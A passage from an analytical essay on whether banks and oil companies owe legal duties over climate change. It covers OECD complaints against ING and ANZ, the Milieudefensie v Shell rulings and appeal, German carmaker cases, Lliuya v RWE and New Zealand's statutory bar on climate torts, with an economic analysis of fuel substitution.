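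| Intermediate targets | Targets for commercial property for 2023 and 2030 | Most other sectors had targets only for 2040 or 2050 |
| Sharing the method | 17 international banks, ING among them, had begun testing PACTA | |
| 1.5°C | Joint call made and discussed with the government in July 2019 | ING still steered by the "well below 2°C" goal |
| Coverage | | Oil traders, investments on ING's own balance sheet and those it managed for others |

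Both sides described the meeting as constructive, and the groups called ING's steps in recent years very relevant. But they objected that the vast majority of its loans to energy companies still went to fossil fuels, while its Dutch competitor Rabobank had reached an even split some years earlier. They also doubted that PACTA was much use for oil and gas, because hardly any oil company had announced adequate plans to meet the Paris goals. The contact point recorded these objections without ruling on them.

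ING's *Terra progress report 2020* (2020) came out in October, too late for the contact point to consider it. By then the bank had developed methods for the remaining four sectors. For oil and gas, it aimed to cut its financing of exploration and production by 19% between 2019 and 2040, an average of less than one percentage point a year.

The effect of the joint lobbying is hard to assess. The groups thought the government had done nothing concrete, but the ministry replied that the International Energy Agency was already working on the question. The agency published its first 1.5°C scenario in October 2020. Institutional investors had made a similar request before ING and the groups did, and Cohen Stuart told Alfsen that theirs was one of many.

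### Complaints against other financiers

The ING case showed that a contact point could take up a complaint about climate change even though the Guidelines did not mention the subject and ING was only a lender. Earlier complaints against producers had failed. The German contact point rejected one about Volkswagen in 2007. In 2012 the Norwegian contact point rejected one about the oil company Statoil's work in the Canadian oil sands, reasoning that the complaint was really aimed at Canada's decision to allow the industry.

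The Dutch statement binds nobody, however, and contact points in other countries are free to read the Guidelines differently. Aristova, Higham and colleagues (2024), in *Corporate Climate Change Responsibilities under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises*, counted 14 climate-related complaints before the 2023 revision. At least three of the others concerned financial institutions, and their outcomes varied:

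| Institution | Contact point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An insurance and banking company | Poland | Agreement in 2019; the company would report more on its emissions and discuss climate change in relation to its own and its clients' activities |
| The British government's export finance agency | United Kingdom | Rejected on other grounds; the 2020 statement took no position on climate change |
| ANZ, an Australian bank | Australia | Accepted in part in 2020; no agreement; bank found consistent with the Guidelines in December 2021 |

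The ANZ case is the most informative because the parties failed to agree and an independent examiner had to decide. Friends of the Earth Australia and three people whose properties had been damaged or destroyed by bushfires filed the complaint in January 2020. They asked ANZ to disclose its financed emissions, set targets in line with the Paris Agreement, analyse how all the sectors it financed would fare under different climate scenarios, and divest from fossil fuels. The contact point excluded the last request at the start because it did not think the Guidelines required divestment.

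The presence of people who had suffered losses did not change the result. The examiner accepted that emissions, including those that banks finance, were increasing the risk of bushfires, but did not think this made every loan that enables emissions a breach. Most of the warming comes from burning the fuel, which happens several steps down the chain from the bank. The examiner thought each party in the chain had its own obligations. The bank's duty was clearest where a client performed worse than it reasonably could, for instance by running a plant without practical technology to cut emissions. On this view, a bank should press the owner of a badly run coal plant to run it better, but need not stop financing coal.

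ANZ had published financed emissions for only two parts of its business, power generation and commercial buildings. The examiner found this acceptable because due diligence is an ongoing process in which a company may set priorities. The bank had also greatly expanded its reporting and commitments in November 2020, after the complaint.

The examiner was wary of adding to the Guidelines. The governments that revised them in 2011 knew about climate change, yet they wrote detailed new provisions on human rights and almost nothing on emissions. The examiner inferred that they had probably not agreed on what to require, and held that a contact point has no mandate to decide this for them. The Dutch reasoning largely holds despite this objection, because the Guidelines refer to international environmental commitments in general, and governments can make new ones after the text is finished, as they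 did in Paris in 2015. The Australian National Contact Point itself accepted that such commitments inform what counts as responsible conduct.

The Dutch and Australian contact points treated the banks more similarly than their conclusions suggest. Both banks had begun to measure their financed emissions and had promised to do more since the complaint. The Dutch contact point praised ING's progress without ruling on a breach, and the Australian one found its bank's progress sufficient. Neither stated how quickly a bank must cut its financed emissions, so either would have been unlikely to find against a bank that could show some improvement each year.

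Neither case established when a lender contributes to a harm and when it is only directly linked to it. That question came up in a separate complaint about palm oil that Milieudefensie and its Indonesian and Liberian sister organisations filed against ING in July 2019. The Dutch National Contact Point recommended that the parties keep discussing when a direct link becomes a contribution, according to its *Evaluatie Eindverklaring Milieudefensie vs ING* (2023).

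The Australian examiner had asked the OECD to clarify what it expected of companies on climate change, and the 2023 revision of the Guidelines provided much of that clarification. *The 2023 Update of the OECD Guidelines Sets Stronger Standards for Companies* interprets the new text as confirming that companies are responsible for addressing climate impacts in their value chains. The groups that complained about ING had invoked the temperature goals through a general phrase about international commitments, which a complainant would no longer have to do. The revised Guidelines are still recommendations, and Milieudefensie has since taken its dispute with ING to court.

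## Does one company owe a duty over a harm that millions cause?

Milieudefensie's lawsuit against ING relies on a duty that Dutch courts first set out in a case against the oil company Shell. Milieudefensie and several other groups sued Shell, which then had its head office in The Hague, in 2019 to make it cut its emissions, and they won in the district court in 2021. The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) set the order aside because it could not determine what percentage Shell had to cut, and the claimants have appealed to the Supreme Court. But the appeal judges agreed that Shell has a legal duty to limit its emissions, even though millions of others also contribute to climate change.

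Germany's highest civil court has since dismissed claims against two carmakers, and New Zealand's parliament has abolished climate claims of this kind.

Paragraph numbers starting with 4 refer to the Dutch district court's reasoning, and those starting with 7 refer to the appeal court's.

### The 2021 order

On 26 May 2021, the district court ordered Shell to cut the group's yearly CO2 emissions by a net 45% by the end of 2030, compared with 2019 (English text in Milieudefensie's *Verdict Climatecase Shell*). The order covered Scopes 1, 2 and 3, so it included emissions from customers burning Shell's oil and gas. Because the target was net, Shell could offset some of its emissions. The claimants would have preferred a 45% cut without offsets, but the court thought this went beyond the scientific consensus (4.4.30).

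The 45% figure came from the UN's climate science panel, which estimated about a 50% chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C if the world's emissions fall by a net 45% between 2010 and 2030 (4.4.29). The court accepted that such pathways describe the whole world and do not show what one company should do (4.4.32). It still used the figure as a guideline for Shell, but let the company decide how to meet it. Measuring Shell's cut from 2019 instead of 2010 was more lenient, because its emissions had risen in between (4.4.38).

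Shell had a duty of result for the emissions of the group's own companies, meaning that it had to achieve the cut. For the emissions of its suppliers and customers, it had only a "significant best-efforts obligation" to take the necessary steps to prevent serious risks, and to use its influence to limit whatever harm remained (4.4.24). This second obligation is close to what a company that contributes to a harm should do under the UN Guiding Principles, though the court did not assign Shell to one of the three degrees of involvement.

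By the court's figures, about 85% of Shell's emissions were Scope 3 (4.4.19), so the weaker duty applied to most of them. The court thought Shell had real influence over these emissions because Shell decides what to sell and can choose not to invest in new oil and gas fields (4.4.25). However, the order set one total for all three scopes and did not mention the two kinds of duty, so it is unclear whether Shell would have broken the order if it had made every reasonable effort and still missed the 45% target. The claimants asked the appeal court to clarify this, but it declined because they had not filed an appeal of their own (7.5).

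The district court made the order because it expected Shell to commit a breach in the future. Shell had no emissions target for 2030, and its longer-term ambitions depended on how fast the rest of society moved (4.5.2). The court did not find Shell's existing emissions unlawful (4.5.8).

### Who can sue, and under which law

The case against Shell could proceed without an identifiable victim because Dutch law lets an organisation sue to protect the similar interests of a large group of people. Nobody therefore had to prove that Shell's emissions would harm a particular person or property. The district court let the claimants represent present and future residents of the Netherlands and of the Wadden Sea region on its coast (4.2.4), but not the whole world population, because climate change will affect people in different places too differently (4.2.3). It turned away the individual claimants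 because they had no interest of their own beyond the shared one (4.2.7).

The court also had to decide which country's law applied. Shell argued that the emissions themselves caused the damage, which would have involved many legal systems because emissions occur all over the world. The court instead treated the adoption of the group's corporate policy in the Netherlands as a cause of damage in its own right (4.3.6). It could then apply one duty under Dutch law to a group of about 1,100 companies operating in 160 countries. Shell at first objected to the use of Dutch law but dropped the objection during the appeal.

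### The objection that one share is too small

Shell argued that it could not solve climate change by itself. The court agreed, but found that Shell still has an "individual partial responsibility" for the emissions it can control or influence, even though others are responsible too. It reasoned that emissions add to the damage wherever they occur (4.4.37), and that every reduction leaves more room in the carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit within a temperature limit (4.4.49).

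The court also noted that the Shell group's emissions across all three scopes exceed those of many countries, including the Netherlands (4.4.5). The comparison is effective because the Dutch Supreme Court had already held in *Urgenda* that the Netherlands must do its part against climate change even though the problem is global. If a country cannot excuse itself by arguing that its share is too small, a company with larger emissions would seem to have a weaker excuse. The comparison is not quite fair to Shell, though, because most of its total comes from customers' use of its fuel, and the countries where those customers live also count those emissions.

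A more serious problem is that the argument applies to everybody. A motorist's emissions also add to the damage, but few people would want a court to order a motorist to drive 45% less. The court avoided this result by tying the duty to a company's size and influence, and it expected much of Shell because of both (4.4.16). But it set no threshold, and it did not even resolve the parties' disagreement about Shell's share of world emissions.

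The Hague Court of Appeal accepted that any reduction in emissions helps (7.106), but it doubted whether an order against Shell would produce one, since competitors might sell the fuel instead. This substitution objection would apply equally to a company with a large share of emissions.

### How the appeal court built the duty

The Dutch Civil Code makes it unlawful to act against "what is generally accepted under unwritten law" (article 6:162). The legislature left this standard of care open so that judges could apply it to situations no statute foresaw. To avoid imposing their own opinions, judges look for objective starting points, such as legislation, fundamental rights, earlier judgments and expert reports (7.2). Dutch courts have a more specific test for dangerous situations, named after a case about an open cellar hatch, but the appeal court did not use it because worldwide climate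 change is not quite the kind of danger courts developed it for (7.3).

The European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life (article 2) and the right to private and family life (article 8). In *Urgenda*, the Supreme Court held that these articles protect the population of a threatened area as well as specific individuals (7.7). In an April 2024 case against Switzerland, the European Court of Human Rights held that states must do their part to protect people from serious effects of climate change (7.9). The appeal court concluded that people undoubtedly have a human right to protection from dangerous climate change (7.17).

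These rights bind governments, and a citizen usually cannot invoke them directly against a company. But a Dutch judge may take the values behind them into account when interpreting an open standard of private law (7.18). Lawyers call this *indirect horizontal effect*. It is horizontal because it concerns two private parties, and indirect because the claim still rests on private law. The rights help to show how careful a company should be, but they do not by themselves determine what it must do.

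**Voluntary standards.** The court connected these rights to companies through the UN Guiding Principles (7.20) and the OECD Guidelines (7.21 and 7.22), which call for Scope 3 targets. It also cited private and international initiatives, including the UN Global Compact, of which Shell was a founding member (7.23). All of these are voluntary, but the court took them as evidence of what society expects of a large company.

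The court had to determine what conduct is generally accepted, and standards that governments and companies have endorsed are reasonable evidence of this. Using the OECD Guidelines in this way did not make them binding, because the court did not treat a breach of them as unlawful in itself. Such standards are better evidence that large companies should limit their emissions than of how much they should limit them.

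It is less clear how much Shell's own endorsement mattered. The district court thought it irrelevant whether Shell had committed itself to the Guiding Principles, because they have universal support (4.4.11). The appeal court mentioned that Shell had endorsed both standards and repeated the point in its conclusion (7.26). If endorsement strengthens the duty, companies have a reason to stop endorsing such standards.

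**Large producers.** The court named three factors that help determine whether a company has breached the standard of care: how serious the danger is, how much the company contributed to it, and how much the company can do about it (7.24). Everyone has some responsibility for the climate, but the obligation applies especially to companies whose products helped create the problem and that can help solve it (7.26). The court expected more of Shell than of most companies because Shell has been a major fossil fuel company for over 100 years (7.55).

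This answers the small-share objection better than simply saying that every tonne counts. A motorist and an oil company both contribute, but the motorist contributes so little, and has so little power to change things, that under the same test the motorist would have to do very little. It is still unclear where the line lies for companies in between, and a mid-sized airline could not tell from the judgment whether it is a company "like Shell".

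Shell also objected that responsibility for Scope 3 emissions would make it liable for its customers' lawful acts. The court replied that the duty concerns Shell's own conduct, and that Shell could hardly deny having any influence over these emissions when it had set targets for them itself (7.99).

**Obeying the rules is not enough.** By 2024, EU climate law required Shell to buy allowances for many of its European emissions, and would soon require them for much of the fuel it sells there. Two other directives required it to report its emissions and draw up a climate plan. Shell argued that these rules prevented a court from imposing further obligations.

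The court disagreed. Neither the EU nor the Dutch legislature had provided that a company complying with the existing rules has no further obligations, and Shell had not named any other country that had done so (7.53). Companies therefore have a duty to reduce their emissions in addition to following the regulations (7.57). A court must still take the regulations into account when deciding what that duty requires (7.54), so compliance counts in a company's favour.

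### What the duty covers

The appeal court came closest to applying the duty when it discussed new oil and gas fields. Shell planned to hold oil production steady until 2030, increase sales of liquefied natural gas by 20–30%, and spend about $40 billion on oil and gas production between 2023 and 2025. More than half of its planned investment was for fields not yet producing (7.60). A platform or pipeline is cheap to run once built, so its owner has an incentive to use it for decades. Cheap fuel from such projects also makes it harder for cleaner energy to compete (7.59).

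The court held that oil companies should take these effects into account when they invest, and that Shell's plans "may be at odds with" its duty (7.61). It did not decide whether they were, because the claimants had asked for a percentage cut in emissions, not a ban on new fields. Milieudefensie nevertheless describes the ruling as a solid basis for new climate lawsuits.

### The German carmakers

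On 23 March 2026 the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, dismissed suits against BMW and Mercedes-Benz. It was the court's first ruling on private liability for climate change. Three directors of the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe had sued as private individuals. They asked the court to stop both companies from selling cars with combustion engines after October 2030, unless the cars added no greenhouse gas to the atmosphere. EU rules allow such sales until at least 2035, according to *Germany's Federal Court of Justice Rejects Climate Cases Against German Automakers* (2026), a note by Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented Mercedes.

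According to the claimants' figures, recorded in the Bundesgerichtshof's Mercedes judgment (2026), Mercedes had 2.71% of world car sales in 2019, and cars produced 7.42% of the world's CO2 emissions. Multiplying the two gives about 0.2% of world emissions, if Mercedes cars pollute as much as the average. The claimants wanted a cap of 516 million tonnes on the emissions of all the cars Mercedes sold from 2022 until the 2030 deadline.

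The plaintiffs argued that Mercedes was using up too much of the carbon budget, so the state would later have to impose drastic restrictions on travel, heating and daily life. They said these restrictions, rather than heat or floods, would harm them by violating their general right of personality, which protects the conditions a person needs to live a self-determined life. Germany's Constitutional Court had already accepted a similar argument against the state, reasoning that a law allowing high emissions now makes harsh restrictions unavoidable later.

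The Bundesgerichtshof thought the right of personality probably did cover such restrictions (paragraphs 14 to 20 of its judgment), but rejected the claim because no law gives Mercedes a fixed emissions budget. Without one, the company's emissions today cannot make later restrictions legally unavoidable. The world and Germany as a whole have such a budget, but the law does not divide it among the German states or sectors such as transport, let alone companies, and dividing it would be a matter for parliament (paragraphs 27 and 28). This reasoning did not rely on 0.2% being too small. The court also said that future climate laws could not be attributed to Mercedes (paragraph 13).

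Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment reaches. Linklaters' *Germany's Federal Court of Justice draws the line* takes it to mean that civil courts cannot require companies that comply with existing emissions rules to go further, but says differently structured claims may still be possible. ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin, thinks the judgment concerns only lawsuits about future restrictions on freedom, and that the court found only that one regulation, the EU's emissions limits for new cars, rules out further duties. ECCHR disputes even that finding, because the regulation limits average emissions per car and not the total. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2026), a constitutional law blog, calls the claim very specific and hard to replicate elsewhere, but says the court's general remarks show remarkable judicial restraint.

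The German and Dutch judgments conflict less than their results suggest. The Dutch claimants, unlike the German ones, relied on the danger that climate change itself poses to life and home. Both courts declined to calculate one company's share of a global or national budget. They do differ on regulation, perhaps partly because the EU's car rules deal directly with the product in the German case and set a timetable for it, while none of the EU rules in the Shell case limited how much oil or gas a company could sell. A company's defence that it obeys the law is stronger where legislation already settles the question before the court.

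### A share of a traceable harm

*Lliuya v. RWE*, which the Higher Regional Court in Hamm, Germany, decided in 2025, involved a more traditional kind of harm. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer in the Peruvian Andes, feared that a growing glacial lake would flood his house. He asked the German power company RWE to pay about 0.5% of the cost of protection, based on his estimate of the company's share of the world's industrial emissions. The court dismissed the claim because it found the risk to his house too low.

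According to *Climate litigation on the rise*, an article by the law firm Weil, the court nevertheless held that emitters may be liable for concrete climate risks to property at a specific site, including the cost of prevention, if the claimant can prove causation. The court indicated that this may also apply to property outside Germany.

In a claim of this kind, a company's small share of emissions reduces what it owes but doesn't excuse it from paying. If RWE is responsible for 0.5% of the emissions, it owes 0.5% of the bill, and others owe the rest. The claimant must show that warming endangers a particular property and that the company's emissions account for a measurable part of that warming, but doesn't have to trace the meltwater to a particular power station.

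The approach works only for harms that have a location and a price. It also requires shares that add up to no more than 100%, and the Scope 3 figures of oil companies and their banks add up to more than that. It would not necessarily reduce emissions, because a company could pay its small share of each bill and keep emitting as before. A proportionate payment would therefore not have satisfied the Shell claimants, who wanted to prevent the harm.

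### New Zealand abolishes the claim

In New Zealand, the claimant in *Smith v Fonterra* sued six large emitters. He relied on public nuisance, an old tort that covers interference with rights the public shares, and on a new tort of damage to the climate system. The Court of Appeal struck out the case in 2021, but the Supreme Court reinstated it in February 2024 and sent it back for a trial due to begin in April 2027, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Climate change tort law change*.

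On 18 August 2026, before the trial could start, Parliament passed an act that bars courts from finding anyone liable in tort for the climate effects of greenhouse gas emissions. The vote was 67 to 53, entirely along coalition lines, according to Columbia Law School's *New Zealand Legislates Away Climate Tort, Part I*. The act applies to future cases and to pending ones, including *Smith v Fonterra*. Verfassungsblog's *New Zealand's Shameful Climate Tort Law* (2026) calls it the first national law to rule out such liability comprehensively.

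New Zealand's bar on climate-related tort claims covers anyone whose activity contributes to emissions directly or indirectly, including through Scope 3, according to Linklaters' *New Zealand introduces statutory bar on climate change-related torts*. A bank's financed emissions are part of its Scope 3, so the bar probably protects lenders too.

The act provides the kind of example that Shell could not give the Dutch court in 2024, a country whose legislature has expressly barred judges from deciding the matter. It does not show that companies never had such a duty, because no court had ruled on that, and the government would have had little reason to legislate if it had been sure the claim would fail.

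### Courts or parliaments

Shell argued that decisions about emissions belong to the legislature, because only the legislature can weigh the climate against all the other interests involved (7.52). Milieu en Mens, a foundation that joined the appeal on Shell's side, argued on behalf of ordinary citizens, who need secure and affordable energy. It wanted climate policy to be decided democratically, with the state able to set reduction percentages for particular companies. New Zealand's government similarly said when it announced its bill that the country should manage its response to climate change nationally, not through "piece-meal litigation in the courts", according to Scoop's *Government Brings Certainty To Climate Change Tort Law*.

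There are good reasons for this view. A court hears only the parties to the case, but an order to sell less fuel would also affect drivers, employees and energy-importing countries. The court deals with one company at a time and cannot compensate those who lose out. Legislators may also have deliberately left a rule out. Shell pointed out that the drafters of the EU's due diligence directive had considered requiring companies to set absolute emissions targets but had not adopted the proposal (7.45).

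The district court replied that deciding whether a company has a legal obligation is "pre-eminently a task of the court" (4.1.3). The Dutch legislature instructed judges to apply an unwritten standard, and judges cannot refuse to apply it just because a case is politically controversial. The appeal court added that a judge can recognise a duty and still leave the choice of means open (7.11). New Zealand's act supports this reply somewhat, because it shows that a parliament can overrule the courts if it dislikes where they are heading. A European parliament would be less free to do so, since the European Convention requires states to protect people from climate change.

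The argument for leaving the matter to legislators is stronger when a court orders a company to cut emissions by a specific percentage than when it only finds that the company owes a duty. Judges routinely decide that someone has been careless without first working out how everyone else should behave. But to decide that Shell must cut its emissions by 45%, rather than 30% or 60%, a court has to take a view on how much other companies, sectors and countries should cut.

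## Why did the 2024 appeal court refuse to set Shell a reduction target?

On 12 November 2024, The Hague Court of Appeal dismissed every claim against Shell, despite recognising the company's duty to limit its emissions. It rejected the claim on Scopes 1 and 2 because it saw no sign that Shell would miss the 45% cut the claimants wanted. For Scope 3, it could not find a percentage that climate science prescribes for a single oil and gas company. It also doubted that an order would lower global emissions, since other companies could sell the fuel Shell stopped selling. Either of these two reasons would have been enough to defeat the Scope 3 claim.

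### Shell's own emissions

A Dutch court can order a company to prevent a future breach only if there is a real threat of one (7.64). Shell's own target was to halve its Scope 1 and 2 emissions between 2016 and 2030. The claimants conceded that this amounts to a 48% cut from 2019, slightly more than they sought. By the end of 2023 these emissions had fallen from 83 to 57 million tonnes, or 31%, so Shell was well over halfway to its target.

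The claimants replied that Shell had changed its targets before. In 2024 it had weakened its 2030 target for emissions intensity from a 20% cut to 15–20%, and dropped its 2035 target of a 45% cut, citing uncertainty about the pace of the energy transition. The court held that the earlier changes did not make Shell likely to miss the target at issue, which it had already largely met (7.65).

This reasoning lets a company avoid an order by adopting a target that nobody can enforce. If Shell abandoned its target in 2028, the claimants would have to start again with two years left. The effect on the climate is limited, though, because Scopes 1 and 2 make up only about 5% of Shell's emissions by the appeal court's figures.

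### Applying a world average to one company

The claimants took their main figure from pathways in which global emissions fall by a net 45% by 2030. There is no agreed way to divide that cut among companies, so the claimants proposed applying the same percentage to each. As fallbacks, they asked for 35% or 25%, based on International Energy Agency (IEA) scenarios that reach net zero later.

The court accepted the scientific consensus on a 45% cut in emissions but pointed out that this figure is an average. Some sectors and countries have to cut more and others less, and Shell's business does not resemble the world economy. Shell sells no coal, which the pathways phase out fastest. Shell says half of its Scope 3 emissions come from transport and a quarter from buildings. In the IEA's 2023 scenario, emissions from electricity fall by almost half between 2022 and 2030, while emissions fall by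 about 40% in buildings, about 25% in transport and 20% in industry.

If the remaining quarter of Shell's Scope 3 emissions came from industry, the weighted average of these figures would be 27.5%. The court did not attempt this calculation, which is crude because it starts from 2022 instead of 2019 and ignores gas burned in power stations. Still, the result suggests that allowing for Shell's customers would lower the percentage but leave it well above zero.

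The court's other objection was that a cap on one company's total emissions can penalise a change that lowers global emissions. If a factory switches from another supplier's coal to Shell's gas, Shell's Scope 3 emissions rise, but global emissions may fall because gas emits less than coal (7.75). This is a good argument against a cap, but its strength depends on how much of Shell's gas replaces coal and how much competes with wind and solar power. The judgment contains no estimate of either.

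### Disagreement over oil and gas

The court then looked for a percentage specific to oil and gas. The parties cited the IEA, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the UN's climate science panel (IPCC), the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) and the Tyndall Centre, a climate research institute. Shell also relied on the expected results of the EU's climate legislation. The cuts by 2030 varied widely:

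| Basis for the figure | Oil | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| IEA net-zero scenario, 2021 | 35% | 18% |
| The same scenario, 2023 update | 28% | 23% |
| UNEP, 2021, as the claimants calculated it | 36% | 28% |
| IISD, 2022 | 30% | 30% |
| IPCC low-demand scenario, as the claimants read it | 47% | 47% |
| EU climate legislation, according to Shell | 12% | 18% |
| Tyndall Centre, richest producing countries | 74% | 74% |
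| Tyndall Centre, poorest producing countries | 14% | 14% |

Some of these figures refer to production and others to emissions from burning the fuel, so they are hard to compare. The claimants converted the experts' figures to a common base year, but the results still ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas, and Shell disputed the conversion. The court considered using the IEA's figures, since neither party had hired the agency. It decided not to because the agency never meant its scenario to bind a particular company and had changed the percentages within two years (7.92).

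The claimants also invoked the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty about a danger does not justify inaction. The court thought the principle did not apply, because everyone agreed about the danger and the uncertainty was about the standard Shell had to meet (7.95).

Much of the disagreement comes from assumptions about coal. *Notes of the Oral Arguments* (Fruytier and Cox, 2026), the claimants' case before the Supreme Court, attributes 48% of the world's CO2 emissions to oil and gas and 81% to all fossil fuels, which leaves about 33% for coal. Suppose that the world must cut its emissions by 45% and that non-fossil emissions stay the same. If coal use ended completely, oil and gas emissions would still have to fall by 25%. If coal emissions fell by only 70%, oil and gas emissions would have to fall by about 46%.

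How quickly coal should be phased out is partly a question of fairness. Many developing countries depend on coal, and the claimants argued that the phase-out in the models is too fast for these countries. Slower cuts in coal would mean faster cuts in oil and gas, especially in rich countries. The court accepted that rich countries must move faster, but could not derive a percentage for Shell from that principle (7.93).

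A court faced with a range might order the lowest figure in it. The claimants' lowest request, 25%, was below every figure in their own converted range. But the IEA's figures for gas were lower still, and a minimum for the whole industry is not necessarily a minimum for each company in it. This last point is the strongest part of the court's reasoning, and it would apply even if the experts agreed on every number in the table.

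### Who else would sell the fuel?

The court found no percentage, and then considered Shell's argument that an order would achieve nothing. A claimant in a Dutch civil case needs a sufficient interest in the claim. To test this, the court compares the situation with and without the order, and refuses the order if the claimant would gain nothing from it (7.102).

The argument succeeded because the district court's 2021 order had left Shell free to choose how to cut its emissions, and the claimants had not challenged this on appeal. About two thirds of the emissions from fuel that Shell sells come from oil and gas that other companies produce and Shell resells. Shell could therefore comply by reselling less, but the producers would find another trader and the customers would burn the same fuel.

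Shell could have met the 45% reduction target by giving up about 55% of its resale business, without closing any wells. Its emissions across all three scopes were 1,631 Mt in 2019 and 1,204 Mt in 2023. A 45% cut from 2019 would bring them to 897 Mt, which is 307 Mt less than in 2023. Burning the fuel Shell resold produced 559 Mt in 2023.

Each side called experts on whether other traders would take over if Shell sold less fuel. Richard Druce, an economist at the consultancy NERA who appeared for Shell, found that the 2001 bankruptcy of Enron, then a major oil and gas trader, had affected the oil market for only a few months. The claimants objected that Enron was mainly a middleman, whereas Shell's trading arm has tankers, refineries and storage terminals, and lends money to independent producers. The court replied that the trading arm could keep offering these services to others while Shell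 sold less fuel (7.108).

The claimants' experts, Erickson and Green, cited research estimating that if the United States stopped issuing licences to extract fossil fuels, world consumption would fall by 0.2 to 0.6 units for every unit of American production withheld. The court set this research aside because it concerned a region as large as the United States rather than one company, and production rather than sales, which competitors can replace more easily (7.107). It also rejected, as too speculative, the idea that an order against Shell would make other companies more cautious about investing (7.109).

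Shell describes the outcome more broadly than the court did. Shell's *Climate Case* (2026) states that the court acknowledged an order would not be effective in reducing global emissions, because others would take over Shell's sales. The court found that nobody had shown a cut in resale would reduce emissions (7.110), but it accepted that limiting production may reduce them (7.106).

### How much would competitors replace?

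The effect of withdrawing fuel from the market depends on how much of it others replace:

net cut = gross cut × (1 − share replaced)

If the American estimate is right, other producers replace 40% to 80% of any production withheld. Not extracting oil that would have emitted 100 Mt would then cut the world's emissions by 20 to 60 Mt. This was the only estimate of its kind in the judgment, and it does not distinguish between oil and gas.

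Replacement is usually partial because of prices. When a producer pumps less, the price rises. Other producers respond by pumping more, and consumers respond by using less. In a simple model of the market, the split depends on how strongly each group reacts to the same rise in price:

share replaced = producers' response ÷ (producers' response + consumers' response)

If other producers respond to price twice as strongly as consumers do, they replace two thirds of the fuel that one producer stops supplying. But when a trader stops reselling fuel, that fuel is still on the market. The price hardly changes, so consumers have little reason to use less, and the share replaced is close to 100%.

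The model supports only one of the court's two reasons for setting the American research aside. The difference between production and resale is decisive, but the size of the cut should matter less than the court thought. A smaller cut raises the price by less, so its net effect shrinks roughly in proportion. Ten companies that each withhold 10 Mt achieve about as much as one that withholds 100 Mt. An exception would be a market in which large exporters use spare capacity to keep the price steady. They could fully offset one company's cut, though probably not a cut by the whole United States.

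Selling an oil field resembles giving up resale, because the oil still comes out of the ground. Emissions from burning fuel that Shell produced and sold fell by 43% between 2019 and 2023, from 564 to 319 Mt, while those from fuel it resold fell by 21%. The court attributed the steeper fall to Shell's sales of production businesses. If the new owners kept those fields running, much of this reduction only moved emissions from Shell's accounts to theirs. The claimants had asked the appeal court to rule out asset sales as a way of complying, but the court declined on procedural grounds to consider the request.

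The formula also assumes that the replacement fuel is equally polluting. If Shell stopped supplying gas to power stations, and coal with twice the emissions per unit of energy replaced 60% of the lost energy, the coal would emit 120 Mt for every 100 Mt saved from gas, so world emissions would rise. If wind power replaced the lost energy instead, the whole 100 Mt would be saved.

### Does substitution defeat the duty?

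The court relied on the substitution argument only to reject the order that the claimants requested. It still recognised Shell's duty to limit its emissions, and it thought it plausible that meeting the Paris goals requires limiting the supply of fossil fuels as well as the demand for them (7.61). A court would therefore have to assess separately any order that Shell could not satisfy by reselling less.

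A stronger version of the argument could threaten the duty itself, which the court based partly on a company's power to help combat the danger. If competitors replaced every barrel that Shell left in the ground, Shell would have no such power on the supply side, and it would be hard to explain the purpose of a duty to produce less. At a replacement rate of 40% to 80%, Shell's power is smaller than its emissions suggest, but still considerable for a company of its size.

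Selling oil is lawful, and the case against it rests on its effect on the climate, so a court can reasonably ask how large that effect is when another company would supply the oil anyway. A shop that sells alcohol to children can't use the same defence, because the sale is forbidden whatever other shops do. But if courts accepted the defence in full for oil, every producer could use it in turn, and no single company could be ordered to produce less, even if a cut by all of them would clearly work. Banks face a version of this problem when another lender can refinance their clients.

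### The appeal to the Supreme Court

Shell answered the claimants' appeal with a cross-appeal. Since Shell won on the outcome, the cross-appeal is presumably aimed at the findings that went against it, above all the finding of a duty. The Supreme Court, which does not rehear evidence, heard both sides on 22 May 2026. As Shell notes, the court's task is to assess whether the appeal court applied the law correctly and gave sufficient reasons.

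That makes some of the 2024 findings easier to challenge than others. The spread of the experts' figures is mainly a matter of evidence, but whether a judge may choose a percentage despite that spread is a question of law. So is whether claimants must accept the least effective way a company might obey an order. To obtain a Scope 3 target, claimants have to overcome the objections to both the percentage and the effectiveness of an order.

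Fruytier and Cox, who represented Milieudefensie against Shell, argued that the sources which establish a duty of care also determine what a company must do to fulfil it. They relied on human rights, voluntary standards such as the OECD Guidelines, and the Dutch rules about creating dangerous situations, which the appeal court had declined to apply directly. They said all of these point to a very substantial reduction in line with the 1.5°C goal. They also argued that states can't solve the problem alone, because multinational companies operate in too many countries for any one government to regulate them and can move when the rules become inconvenient. Shell moved its head office from The Hague to London in 2022.

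If oil and gas cause nearly half of CO2 emissions, the world cannot meet its goals without using much less of both. The industry's size is therefore a persuasive reason why Shell has to contribute, which the appeal court already accepted, but it doesn't explain why Shell's reduction should be 45%.

Shell repeated its argument that emissions limits are for lawmakers to set, according to Insurance Journal (2026). AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reported that Shell called a binding target ineffective and counter-productive. According to Fruytier and Cox, Shell argues that the world will need oil and gas for a long time, that it provides energy security by meeting that demand, and that a target would be ineffective because others will meet the demand if Shell does not.

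The parties filed their final written submissions on 17 July 2026. Milieudefensie's *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026) accuses Shell of contradicting itself in them. Shell argued that a reduction order could cause energy shortages, or even leave armed forces without fuel, but also that other companies would supply the oil and gas instead. These arguments can't both be fully true at once, because the replacement share in the formula would have to be low for a serious shortage and high for the order to be ineffective. Shell could answer that replacement takes time, so an order might disrupt supplies at first but achieve little in the end.

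Milieudefensie's position has a similar weakness. The group dismisses the warnings of shortages, partly because European armed forces account for only 1% of Europe's emissions and Shell could go on supplying them. But an order that reduces the world's emissions must lead some people to burn less fuel, because it costs more or because they have found an alternative. The more effective the order, the more its effects on consumers matter, and Shell thinks a legislature should weigh those effects.

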